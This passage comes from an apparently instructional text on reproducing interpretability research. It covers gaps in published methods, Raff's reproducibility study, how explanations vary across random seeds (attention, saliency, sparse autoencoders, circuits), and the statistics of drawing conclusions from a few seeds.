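The students report no significant difference between the results with the two sets of values. This suggests that the method tolerates a wide range of settings on this easy task, but it doesn't confirm the algorithm. The students' search for λ started at 0.001 and ended there, and a different starting value might have led to a different result.

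The students tentatively verified all the main claims. Changing an α factor turned one digit into another, and replacing it with random values cut the classifier's accuracy, while doing the same to the β factors had little effect. The check isn't fully independent, because the students took the estimator of C from the original code and only made it faster. The program uses C to train the model, and the students also plotted it as evidence of causal influence, so an error in the estimator could have affected both the training and the plots. The accuracy test is better evidence because it doesn't use the estimator as its measure.

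### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer learns a new set of edge weights for every prediction it explains. PGExplainer instead trains one small network that takes the graph network's internal description of two connected nodes and outputs the importance of the edge between them. Once trained, it can explain new predictions without retraining. Luo and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 24.7% over the leading baseline in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen important edge ranks above a randomly chosen unimportant one. They can measure this on synthetic datasets such as BA-Shapes, where small house-shaped patterns in the graph determine the labels and the edges of those patterns count as the correct explanation.

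In the NeurIPS meta-review of *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), the reviewers called the empirical results "really strong" and asked the authors to ensure reproducibility. The authors released their code in TensorFlow, and Holdijk and colleagues (2021) re-implemented the method in PyTorch in *[Re] Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*.

The original authors link to this re-implementation report from their repository, flyingdoog's *PGExplainer*, and thank the re-implementers, but warn that its graph convolutional networks (GCNs), the models being explained, differ from theirs. This difference can affect the scores in two ways. A different GCN may rely on different edges, so the correct explanation may change even though the benchmark's answer key stays the same. It also gives PGExplainer different inputs to learn from.

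The warning includes no figure for the effect on AUC. A re-implementer could measure it by running both versions of PGExplainer on both sets of GCNs. If the scores change with the GCN but not with the explainer code, the explainer code is probably fine. If the two versions get different scores on the same GCN, they differ in some detail that is left unclear in the paper. The re-implementer should also run GNNExplainer on both sets, since the published claim is about the gap between the two methods.

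*Efficient GNN Explanation via Learning Removal-based Attribution* (2023) uses the re-implementers' trained GCNs from the Holdijk repository and lists their test accuracy, which is 1.00 for BA-Shapes but only 0.72 for BA-Community, a harder dataset made from two BA-Shapes graphs. A network that misclassifies 28% of the nodes may not be using the intended patterns, and an explainer that faithfully showed this would get a lower AUC. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity* addresses a similar problem by reporting the network's training accuracy next to every measurement and discarding any network below 0.7.

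### Raff's 255 attempts

These cases show how gaps arise but not how often they stop a reproduction. In the best-known record, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reviewed his own attempts to implement methods from 255 papers published from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some tolerance for speed-ups, rankings and exact numbers. He reproduced 162 papers (63.5%).

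Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and found ten that were significantly related to whether he could reproduce it. He succeeded more often with papers that specified their hyperparameters or had more tables, and less often with papers that had more equations per page. He reproduced none of the papers that needed a computing cluster. Readability had the strongest relationship with success, and he reproduced all 45 papers that he rated "excellent". But he defined readability by how many readings he needed before his program was essentially complete, so the rating partly measures how the attempt went. With 26 tests at the 5% level, one or two false positives are likely. The results for tables (p = 0.010) and equations (p = 0.004) would not remain significant after a standard correction for this, while the result for hyperparameters easily would.

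The most striking numbers concern email. The last row of this table follows from Raff's totals:

| | Papers | Reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors replied | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| Authors did not reply | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| No contact | 205 | 139 | 68% |

Raff appears to have emailed authors mainly when he was stuck, since he reproduced only 23 of the 50 papers he asked about. He reproduced 85% of the papers whose authors replied and 4% of the rest. The replies may have supplied missing details, but authors who reply may also keep better records and write more careful papers, so this gap may overstate how much emailing them helps.

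Whether authors had released code made no significant difference to Raff's success in reproducing their papers. Raff didn't use the code, and authors who release it may feel free to leave details out of the text. Pineau and colleagues describe the code submission policy and reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. A code submission policy makes reruns easier, but Raff's results suggest it doesn't necessarily make papers more complete.

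Raff kept no record of why each attempt failed. The causes he lists from memory are unclear notation, missing steps, gradients he had to derive himself and missing hyperparameters. He rarely suspected that a result was false. His sample reflects one programmer's interests and includes well-known algorithms for which lecture notes were available. It provides little direct evidence about explainable AI, where a re-implementer may have to rebuild the classifier as well as the explainer.

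### A procedure for resolving gaps

Werner, Layaida and colleagues recommend starting with the available code, then moving to another implementation, and only then to other datasets, so that problems come to light early. Within that order, the most useful tool is a log of every gap, which the re-implementer starts on the first reading. Four entries from the cases above might look like this:

| Gap | Possible readings | What settled it |
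|---|---|---|
| Perturbation limit ε | 0.001 in the paper, 0.003 in the experiment | The authors' reply |
| VGG-16 variant | With or without batch normalisation | Training code in a repository |
| Colour scale of the heatmaps | Many | Nothing; the students chose their own |
| "Plateaus" in Algorithm 1 | A reversal, or a change below some threshold | Nothing; the students assumed a reversal |

The last two rows matter most to a reader, because there the re-implementation depends on a guess.

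If testing a second interpretation takes little compute, running both is better than arguing about which is right. Changing ε means editing one number and repeating a post-hoc experiment. Testing another meaning of "plateaus" requires training many models. Verhoeven and colleagues needed 34 minutes per model for the 3s and 8s, so twenty combinations would take more than 11 hours on one GPU. A coarse search on the smallest dataset can show whether the choice makes any difference. The log should include every interpretation tried, since a team that tries ten and reports the best one may have found only a lucky run.

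The control run on the baseline should come before any work on the new method. For the bird experiment, this means training the VGG-16 network, comparing its accuracy with the published figure, and then checking ordinary Grad-CAM before adding the contrastive weights.

Each loss and metric also needs a test on an input with a known answer. The five-block goldfish example, with probabilities from 0.90 down to 0.05, should give a deletion score of 0.265. An AUC function should return 1 when the edge weights match the answer key perfectly and 0.5 when all weights are equal. The influence measure C should be zero when the classifier's output does not depend on the α factors, and log 2, or about 0.69, when α fully determines the choice between two equally common classes.

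The contrastive method allows an especially sharp test, because there are two ways to compute it. For gradients, the derivative of the softmax gives

∇pₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) · φᵗ(weighted)

With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from before, goldfish has a probability of 0.665. The gradient of the probability must therefore be 0.223 times the weighted explanation at every pixel. If the ratio varies, one of the two programs has a bug. A similar check works for the nudging equations. When ε is 0.003, a pixel that starts at 0.5 and always moves upwards must end at exactly 0.503, and one that starts at 0.999 must stop at 1.

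Re-implementers should write to the authors in the first week, as soon as they log a gap that could change the result. Authors may need time to find old files, and the repaired code for generative causal explanations arrived only after the students had begun their own. Narrow questions work best, because "Which value of ε produced this figure?" takes a minute to answer, while "Can you help us reproduce your paper?" may get no reply. The final report should state which details came from the authors, because other readers of the paper don't have them.

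### "Not reproducible from the published material"

A remaining gap can change the verdict if plausible ways of filling it lead to different answers, or if nobody can fill it well enough to run the experiment.

| What happens across the plausible readings | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|
| The gain appears under all of them | Reproduced; the gap is harmless |
| The gain appears under some | Not reproducible from the published material, unless the authors or their code identify the right reading |
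| The gain appears under none, and the baseline matches | Evidence that the claim does not hold |
| The team cannot build or run the method | Not reproducible from the published material |

For the second row, the conclusion depends on the authors' reply. If they confirm the reading that gives the gain, the result has been reproduced with their help, and the paper needs a correction. If they confirm a reading that gives no gain, the failure to reproduce the gain counts against the claim. If they don't reply, calling the claim false would mean guessing what they did.

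Different claims in the same paper can receive different verdicts. The perturbation result in "Why Not Other Classes?" could be reproduced after the authors supplied the right ε, but the heatmaps cannot be reproduced from the published material. The main claims about generative causal explanations held up, but the description of Algorithm 1 is too vague for it to count as reproduced or refuted. For PGExplainer, a difference in AUC between two sets of GCNs would not justify calling the original numbers false.

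Calling a result "not reproducible from the published material" is still a criticism, because readers can't check the result or build on it with confidence. The authors can fix that most easily. But the verdict also depends on how long the re-implementer tried. Raff's longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off, and a student team that stopped after four weeks would have recorded the same paper as a failure.

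## How far explanations change between random seeds

Even after a re-implementer has filled in the details missing from a paper, explanations can differ because of the random seed. If they usually change a lot between seeds, a saliency map that looks nothing like the published one is weak evidence of a mistake, and a small gain from a single run is equally weak evidence of an improvement.

### Where randomness enters

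| Source | What changes | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The network's starting point | The trained model |
| Data order | Which examples the network sees together, and when | The trained model |
| Augmentation and dropout | Random crops and flips of the images; units switched off at random during training | The trained model |
| Data split | Which examples go into training and which into testing | The trained model and the test cases |
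| Sampling in the explainer | LIME's patches, RISE's masks | The explanation |
| Training of the explainer | The starting weights of FastSHAP or a sparse autoencoder | The explanation |
| Random controls | Which pixels a "random" baseline masks | The baseline's score |
| GPU arithmetic | The order in which the hardware adds numbers | Any of these |

GPU arithmetic can change a result even when every seed is fixed. Computers round each sum, so the order of addition matters. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and some operations add the partial results in whatever order the threads finish. The first differences are tiny, but every training step builds on the one before, so two runs with the same seed can end with noticeably different weights. Deep-learning libraries offer deterministic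 settings, which are often slower and don't cover every operation.

"We used two seeds" can mean several things. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed sets both the initial weights of a sparse autoencoder and the data samples it learns from. Other researchers keep the data fixed and vary only the initial weights. A re-implementer who gives each source of randomness its own seed can vary one at a time and find out which affects the explanations. The test images should stay the same across runs, since differences between easy and hard images would otherwise be mixed with differences between seeds.

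### Variance between models and between explainer runs

Suppose a re-implementer trains three networks and computes the insertion score twice on each, with two explainer seeds (the numbers are invented):

| | Explainer seed 1 | Explainer seed 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.705 |
| Network B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.745 |
| Network C | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.725 |

Each score is an overall mean, plus a deviation that belongs to the network, plus a deviation that belongs to the explainer run. If the two deviations are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

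σ²(total) = σ²(model) + σ²(explainer)

The two scores for each network have a variance of 0.00005, which estimates the explainer part. The three means have a variance of 0.0004. Each mean averages two runs, so this variance includes half of the explainer variance. Subtracting that half gives the model part, 0.0004 − 0.000025 = 0.000375. The total of the two parts is 0.000425. As standard deviations, these are 0.007 for the explainer, 0.019 for the model and 0.021 overall.

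Someone who had only network A would report 0.705 ± 0.007, about a third of the true spread. Running the explainer more often would not fix this. With a networks and b explainer runs on each, the variance of the overall mean is

σ²(model)/a + σ²(explainer)/(ab)

The mean of ten explainer runs on one network has a standard deviation of 0.0195, compared with 0.0065 for the mean of one run on each of ten networks. Both designs produce the same number of explanations, but the second requires training nine more networks, which is presumably why the first is so common. Petsiuk and colleagues used the first design to get the ± 0.0006 they report for RISE.

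How much variation between seeds matters depends on the claim. A claim about one downloaded network only needs to account for variation from the explainer. When two post-hoc methods explain the same networks, some of the variation between networks cancels out of the comparison, since a network that is easy to explain tends to raise both scores. Much less cancels with a training-time method such as LICO, because the method and its baseline produce different networks.

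### Attention weights

Some text networks contain an attention layer, which gives each word a weight so that the weights add up to 1. Researchers often read these weights as an explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against this in *Attention is not Explanation*, because they found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that nobody had measured how much attention weights vary in ordinary training. Without that baseline, a reader can't tell whether the differences Jain and Wallace found are unusual.

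Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models per dataset with different initial weights and compared the attention weights the models gave to the words in each test text. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical attention weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. On SST, a set of short film-review sentences, the attention weights were surprisingly robust to a change of seed. On Diabetes, where the model reads hospital discharge summaries, the weights for patients without the diagnosis were close to arbitrary. The divergent weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients were therefore less impressive than they looked, since changing the seed could also change the weights a lot.

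Wiegreffe and Pinter show these results as plots without summary numbers, so a re-implementer would have to compare them by eye. The two datasets differ in length as well as subject. An SST sentence averages 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a discharge summary 1,858, and the longer text leaves far more room for disagreement. Learned attention also adds little on SST, where the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.831 with learned weights and 0.822 with equal weights for every word.

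Later results are mixed. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found extremely unstable attention on Diabetes, and reduced the instability by averaging sets of weights. But *SEAT* (2022) reports that ordinary attention is unstable on SST too, and that the divergences between seeds have a heavy tail. The two SST findings may be compatible, because a heavy tail can mean that attention weights stay the same for most sentences but change completely for a few. In that case, a low average divergence doesn't guarantee that the explanation for a particular sentence is stable.

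These experiments used small networks of a kind that transformers have since largely replaced. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine training seeds of each of four Pythia language models (14 to 410 million weights). Such heads emerged in every size at around 1,000 training steps, and the curves for different seeds were strikingly similar. Their positions in the network varied more. A retrained copy can therefore reproduce the finding that the model develops a previous-token head early in training, but probably not the finding that this is head 4 in layer 3. The numbering of heads within a layer is also arbitrary.

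### Models of nearly equal accuracy

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, give the clearest figures for ordinary feature attributions. They trained 500 models on each of five tabular datasets and 200 on each of two image datasets, changing only the initial weights. They explained each prediction by its gradient with respect to the input features. Computing this gradient involves no random step, so the differences between explanations belong to the model part of the variance.

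For the tabular data they drew 24 models and compared all 276 pairs. They also did something that many stability studies omit, and measured how similar the explanations of two unrelated cases are within a single model. The table gives the average overlap between the five most important features (1 means the same five) and the rank correlation over all features:

| Dataset | Top-5 overlap: same case, two models | Top-5 overlap: two cases, one model | Rank correlation: same case, two models | Rank correlation: two cases, one model |
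|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Seizure | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Warfarin | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Adult (income) | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

Two German Credit models trained with different random seeds agree on little more than one of an applicant's five most important features. On Seizure, two models' explanations of the same recording are hardly more similar than their explanations of different recordings. Overlap is much higher on Taiwanese Credit, at 0.76, but explanations of two random customers already overlap by 0.55. The accuracy of the Taiwanese Credit models hardly varies, averaging 82.0% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

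Changing a single training example, with the seed held fixed, reduced the top-5 overlap to 0.49 on German Credit and 0.25 on Seizure. On the other three tabular datasets, it stayed at 0.89 or above. German Credit has only 800 examples, which probably explains part of its instability.

For image data, whether saliency maps differed more between models or between images depended on the dataset. Black and colleagues compared the maps using a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For tissue photographs, two models' maps of the same image scored 0.82, while one model's maps of different images scored 0.18. For Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, two models' maps of the same garment scored 0.25, while one model's maps of two different garments scored 0.50.

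Raw gradients are noisy, and these figures don't carry over to Grad-CAM's averaged gradients on ImageNet. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that models with matching accuracy have matching explanations. Averaging explanations over more models steadily increased agreement, but the result describes a group of models, while most papers explain a single one.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on one model

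A sparse autoencoder splits a fixed model's activity into features, so the variation can't come from the model. The autoencoder's seed is an explainer seed, even though it controls a training run.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the initial weights. Features come out in no particular order, so they paired each feature in one autoencoder with a partner in the other, using an algorithm that finds the pairing with the highest average similarity. Each feature has two sets of weights, one for detecting it and one for writing it back. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner under both sets of weights, with a cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) of at least 0.7.

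Two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. With nine trained, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still had no counterpart in any of the others. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features and different seeds shared 30%. These figures depend on the chosen similarity cut-off of 0.7, but less than they otherwise would, because the similarities fall into a high group and a low group.

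Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic check rated that description as accurate. The feature paired with it in the second autoencoder responded to short character groups inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder might have concluded that the model has no feature for such citations.

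This was surprising because earlier work had found autoencoders stable across seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features* calls its training runs robust on the basis of two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose mention earlier reports of over 90% shared features in GPT-2. They attribute the difference to the earlier use of smaller autoencoders and an older design, which penalises the total activity of the features. The newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features, depended more on the seed even at the same sparsity. The overlap between seeds increased with longer training and decreased as features were added.

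Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) have since reported more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across seeds, models, layers and autoencoder designs, they find that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and preserve the model's predictions. Removing a single unstable feature has little effect. Many unstable features also belong to a low-dimensional subspace that reappears across seeds. Two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. Similarly, autoencoders trained with different seeds may learn different features that describe the same subspace.

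That helps with claims about the model's activity as a whole, but much less with a paper whose main evidence is one named feature. The seed also matters when researchers compare autoencoder designs. Barez and colleagues point out that a difference between two designs means little if it is smaller than the difference between two seeds of the same design, and that few published comparisons include this check.

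### Circuits found in one model

To find a circuit, researchers score the importance of every connection between a language model's components. They run the model on a prompt, replace the activity on one connection with the activity from an altered prompt, and record how much the output changes. A connection's score is its average change over many prompts, and the connections with the largest scores form the circuit. Testing connections one by one is slow, so most programs estimate the scores from gradients.

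Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. For each they drew 100 new prompt sets at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and searched for the circuit again on each new set. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 50 in common, score 50/150, or 0.33.

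Méloux and colleagues found that the circuits were highly unstable under nearly every change they tried. The gradient estimates explain only part of this instability, because scores still varied widely from prompt to prompt when the researchers computed every score exactly on one task in GPT-2 small. The final selection adds to the instability, because a connection just above the cut-off in one sample can fall just below it in the next.

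Only some of these changes are due to chance. Drawing new prompts from the same pool adds random variation, as a new seed does, but replacing a mean with a median, or one kind of altered prompt with another, changes the method. If a paper leaves out such a setting, it belongs in the log of gaps, because adding its effect to the seed variance would hide a deliberate choice. None of the experiments retrained the language model, so they don't measure the model's contribution to the variance.

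Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, take up two of these sources. To reduce the variation from new prompts, they changed the gradient estimate. The usual method moves in small steps from the altered prompt to the original, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in a connection's activity. Their method multiplies each gradient by the change during its own step, then adds up the products. They tested it on four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. Circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as with the usual method, and often more, so some of the instability came from the explainer and was removed by improving it.

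Rewording the prompts differs from changing the seed because it may change which circuit the model uses. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, written in several sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, on the verb task, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The researchers conclude that the model really uses different circuits for different wordings. Pooling all the templates would give an average that depends on the mix of templates in the sample.

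A scoring formula can also create variation. The usual score divides the circuit's effect on the output by the whole model's effect and measures how far the ratio is from 1. If the model's effect is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.40, the error is 0.2. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, the two effects still differ by 0.10, but the error is 10. Wu and colleagues attribute the most extreme scores on single prompts largely to this division and consider them mostly harmless.

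### Noise measured after the main experiment

In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026) present an explainer that, like their baseline SubgraphX, makes random choices as it searches for the part of a graph that matters most. They state openly that every curve in their main figures is a single run. In an appendix, they rerun their method with new seeds on 20 graphs per dataset to see how much the scores change.

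The appendix gives two different numbers of seeds, and one of the spreads in the main text differs greatly from the value in the tables. The figures below are for fidelity on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, with explanations of up to 12 edges. VGAE and GNTK are the two measures of graph similarity that the explainer can use.

| | In the text | In the appendix tables |
|---|---|---|
| Number of seeds | 3 | 5 |
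| Standard deviation, VGAE version | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Standard deviation, GNTK version | 0.017 | 0.014 |

The text and the tables may come from different batches of runs, but the conclusion that depends on these numbers holds in both cases. When Verma and colleagues removed a library of known molecular patterns, fidelity changed by 0.0016 in one version and 0.0076 in the other. Both changes are smaller than one standard deviation in either set of figures. The team sensibly concludes that it could not detect an effect, rather than that there is none.

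Their noise estimate is too large for the main experiment on MUTAG, because it comes from averages over 20 graphs, which fluctuate more than an average over the roughly 148 graphs used there. If the search errors are independent from graph to graph, a standard deviation of 0.015 would shrink to about 0.006. But the estimate also leaves out the variance between trained models, because all the reruns on a dataset explain the same network. On MUTAG their method beats SubgraphX by more than the measured noise at most explanation sizes, but it is unknown whether it would also win on a second network trained on the same molecules. To check the comparison, a reader would also need the spread for SubgraphX, which the appendix tables don't give.

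The spread across seeds also differs a lot between datasets. With explanations of up to 10 edges, the standard deviation of fidelity for the VGAE version is 0.061 on BA-2Motif and 0.008 on BAMultiShapes, both synthetic datasets. Using one dataset's standard deviation to estimate another's could therefore give a figure that is wrong by a factor of more than seven.

### If the models really differ

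Defenders of an explanation method can argue that different explanations are harmless if they describe different models. Two doctors may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, and an accurate account of their reasoning should show that. Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can also give the same answers but have different gradients. They start with any two-class model, which assigns a class by the sign of its output, and any unrelated smooth function with bounded values. Within each region where the model gives one answer, they shift the function up or down by a constant until it has the right sign. The new model gives the same answers everywhere, but away from the boundaries its gradients are those of the unrelated function. An explainer that reports gradients faithfully must then give unrelated explanations for the two models.

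When models are retrained with different seeds, their explanations may differ because the models themselves differ, which an experiment can test. This can't account for differences between sparse autoencoders or resampled circuits, where the model stayed the same.

The first step is to run the explainer on one trained model with several random seeds. If the maps already differ as much as they do between models, the explainer is unstable and no further test is needed. If they agree, the explainer is stable but could still be wrong. For example, a program that traces the outlines in a photograph would give the same map for every seed and every model.

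The second step is to check whether the models respond to different parts of the input. Suppose the explainer marks the head of a goldfish for model A and the tail for model B. The experimenter hides each region in turn and records how far the probability of "goldfish" falls in both models. The drops below are invented:

| | Hide the head | Hide the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: drop in model A | 0.40 | 0.10 |
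| Case 1: drop in model B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Case 2: drop in model A | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Case 2: drop in model B | 0.29 | 0.30 |

In case 1, each model's performance drops more when its own region is hidden. The extra drop is 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, so the explainer has detected a real difference between the models. In case 2, the extra drops are only 0.02 and 0.01. Both models use the head and the tail about equally, so the contrast between them comes from the explainer. The experimenter needs to average these results over many images and several pairs of models, and to hide regions of equal size. It is also better to hide them with a method the explainer doesn't use, or the test will favour the explainer, as the distortion test favoured CartoonX. For circuits, the equivalent is to run the circuit from one model, or one sentence template, on the other's task and see whether it fails.

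Even if every model turns out like case 1, the differences are harmless only for some purposes. A bank that wants to know why its current model refused a loan needs a faithful explanation of that model, so other seeds are irrelevant. An applicant has a reasonable complaint if they improve the two things that counted against them and are then judged by a retrained model that penalizes different things. A paper's claim that its training method produces better explanations applies to all the models the method might produce, so all the variation between them is relevant.

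The same reasoning helps a re-implementer whose saliency maps don't match the published ones. Training a few more networks with different seeds shows how much the maps vary from the seed alone. If the published map differs from all of them by more than they differ from one another, the cause is more likely to be a missing detail or a bug than the seed.

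## What three or five seeds can establish

A re-implementer who trains a few more networks can estimate the mean and standard deviation of the results. After three runs, the estimate of the standard deviation is very rough because three results can easily be close together by chance, and a confidence interval has to allow for this.

### Intervals and detectable gaps

For n runs with different seeds, the 95% interval for the true mean is

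mean ± t · s/√n

The 95% confidence interval for the mean of n runs is the observed mean ± t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the runs. The standard error, s/√n, measures how far the mean of n runs typically lies from the true mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is 4.30 for three runs, falling towards 1.96 as the number of runs grows. The insertion scores 0.71, 0.73 and 0.75 have a standard deviation of 0.02, so their interval is 0.73 ± 0.05.

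A comparison involves two uncertain means. If both methods have the same spread s and each gets n independent seeds, the standard error of the gap between them is s√(2/n). The observed gap counts as detected if it exceeds t standard errors, where t now reflects 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. A true gap of exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time, since the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be larger:

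gap ≈ (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) · s · √(2/n)

With three seeds per method, this is (2.78 + 0.94) × 0.816 = 3.04 standard deviations. The exact calculation, which the table uses, gives 3.07.

| Seeds per method | 95% interval for one mean, ± standard deviations | Gap with an 80% chance of detection, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.98 | 5.65 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 3.07 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.32 |
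| 20 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

If accuracy varies by 0.4 points between seeds, three seeds per method will reliably detect a gap of 1.2 points, and ten will detect a gap of 0.5. The third seed helps most, cutting the confidence interval from 8.98 to 2.48 standard deviations, and two more seeds halve it. After that, halving the detectable gap takes about four times as many seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares game-playing agents with and without memory, reports that detecting a 10-point difference in the share of seeds that learn the task takes 93 seeds, and a 5-point difference takes 369.

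Running the explainer more often on the same networks helps much less than training more networks. The invented networks in the previous section had standard deviations of 0.019 between models and 0.007 between explainer runs. To detect a gap of 0.02 in insertion score, a re-implementer would need about 17 networks per method with one explainer run each, or 15 with ten runs each.

All these figures assume that results follow a bell curve. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-analysed a public collection of 1,000 small image networks that differ only in the seed. Most accuracies lay close together, but a minority of seeds did much worse, the worst 8 points below the median. Three seeds would miss the worst tenth of such a collection 73% of the time, and the interval would then be too narrow.

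### A worked example

Suppose a re-implementer trains a baseline and a new method with three seeds each and gets these accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| Seed | Baseline | Method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 77.63 | 78.30 | 0.67 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The 95% interval for the gain is 0.67 ± 4.30 × 0.35/√3, or −0.2 to 1.5, even though the method wins on all three seeds and many papers would print its mean in bold. The data are compatible with no gain and with a gain more than twice the observed one.

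Three wins out of three are weak evidence that a method works. If the method had no effect, each gain would be positive with probability 1/2, so all three would be positive one time in eight. Five wins out of five would happen one time in 32, or about 3%. If a loss on every seed would also have counted as a finding, that probability doubles to about 6%, which misses the usual 5% standard.

Three runs also give a very imprecise estimate of the spread. In the example, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation of the gains runs from 0.18 to 2.2. If the true value is near 0.35, five seeds would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.6. If it is near 2, even twenty seeds would probably be too few.

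### When pairing by seed is legitimate

The calculation above takes the difference within each seed before averaging. That makes sense only if the seed fixes something both runs share. The clearest case is two post-hoc methods that explain the same trained network. Two training runs can also share a data split or the order of the training examples.

Two training methods run with the same seed can still start from different weights and see the data in a different order. This can happen when one method adds a layer, which may draw extra random numbers at the start. Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training an image model, each run with seeds 42 and 123. The scores of individual test images correlated at 0.878 between runs with the same seed and at 0.876 between runs with different seeds, so there was no sign that sharing a seed had made the runs more alike.

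If r is the correlation between the two methods across seeds, the variance of the gain is

s²(gain) = s²(A) + s²(B) − 2r · s(A) · s(B)

If two methods' results on the same seeds are positively correlated, pairing them by seed narrows the spread of the differences between them. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds that pairing loses no efficiency if the correlation is zero. That is true of the variance, but a paired analysis of three seeds has only 2 degrees of freedom, compared with 4 for an unpaired one, and this widens the confidence interval. In the worked example, the correlation is 0.65, and pairing cuts the standard error from 0.33 to 0.20. But the t multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 2.78 to 4.30, so the interval only shrinks from ± 0.93 to ± 0.87. When the two methods have similar spreads, pairing typically narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds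 about 0.58 with three seeds, 0.31 with five or 0.14 with ten.

If the two runs in a row share no randomness, their pairing is arbitrary. Moving the baseline results to different rows could pair 78.1 with 77.9, 77.2 with 78.4 and 77.6 with 78.6. The mean gain is still 0.67, but one pair now shows a loss and the interval runs from −1.2 to 2.5. Re-implementers should decide whether to pair runs before they see the results, since otherwise they can pick whichever analysis looks better.

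### Misreading the "±"

Readers often compare two results by whether their ± ranges overlap, but this check is unreliable. For example, if two methods with ten independent seeds each score 77.6 ± 0.5 and 78.2 ± 0.5, where ± is the standard deviation, the ranges overlap heavily, and even the 95% intervals for the two means overlap slightly. The 95% interval for the gap, however, runs from 0.13 to 1.07, which excludes zero. The uncertainty of the gap is smaller than the sum of the two means' uncertainties, because two independent means are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions. With three seeds per method, the check can also mislead in the other direction, because standard-error bars can fail to touch even when chance alone would produce such a gap more than 20% of the time.

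Many tables don't say what the ± means. For "0.73 ± 0.02" from three seeds, the 95% interval is 0.68 to 0.78 if 0.02 is the standard deviation, and 0.64 to 0.82 if it is the standard error. A re-implementer can sometimes find out which it is by recomputing the figure from published per-seed results, and should otherwise record it as a missing detail.

Treating test images as separate training runs is a more serious error. Suppose three networks each explain 5,000 images, and the insertion score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across images and 0.02 across networks. Pooling all 15,000 scores gives a 95% interval of ± 0.003. Using the three network means gives ± 0.05, which is about 15 times as wide. The narrow interval applies only to these three networks and not to others trained the same way.

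Knopov and Shvai simulated two methods with no true difference and computed 95% confidence intervals by resampling only the test items. When the spread between seeds was 0.01, these intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Averaging over up to twelve runs did not help, because the calculation still ignored the differences between runs.

Extra seeds can't replace test items either. *Memory or a Clock?* tested its two agents on 64 maps. Estimating the gap between them to within 5 points took 21 seeds if the claim covered only those maps, and 178 if it extended to new ones. Adding maps would have been more efficient than adding seeds.

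### Best seeds and many comparisons

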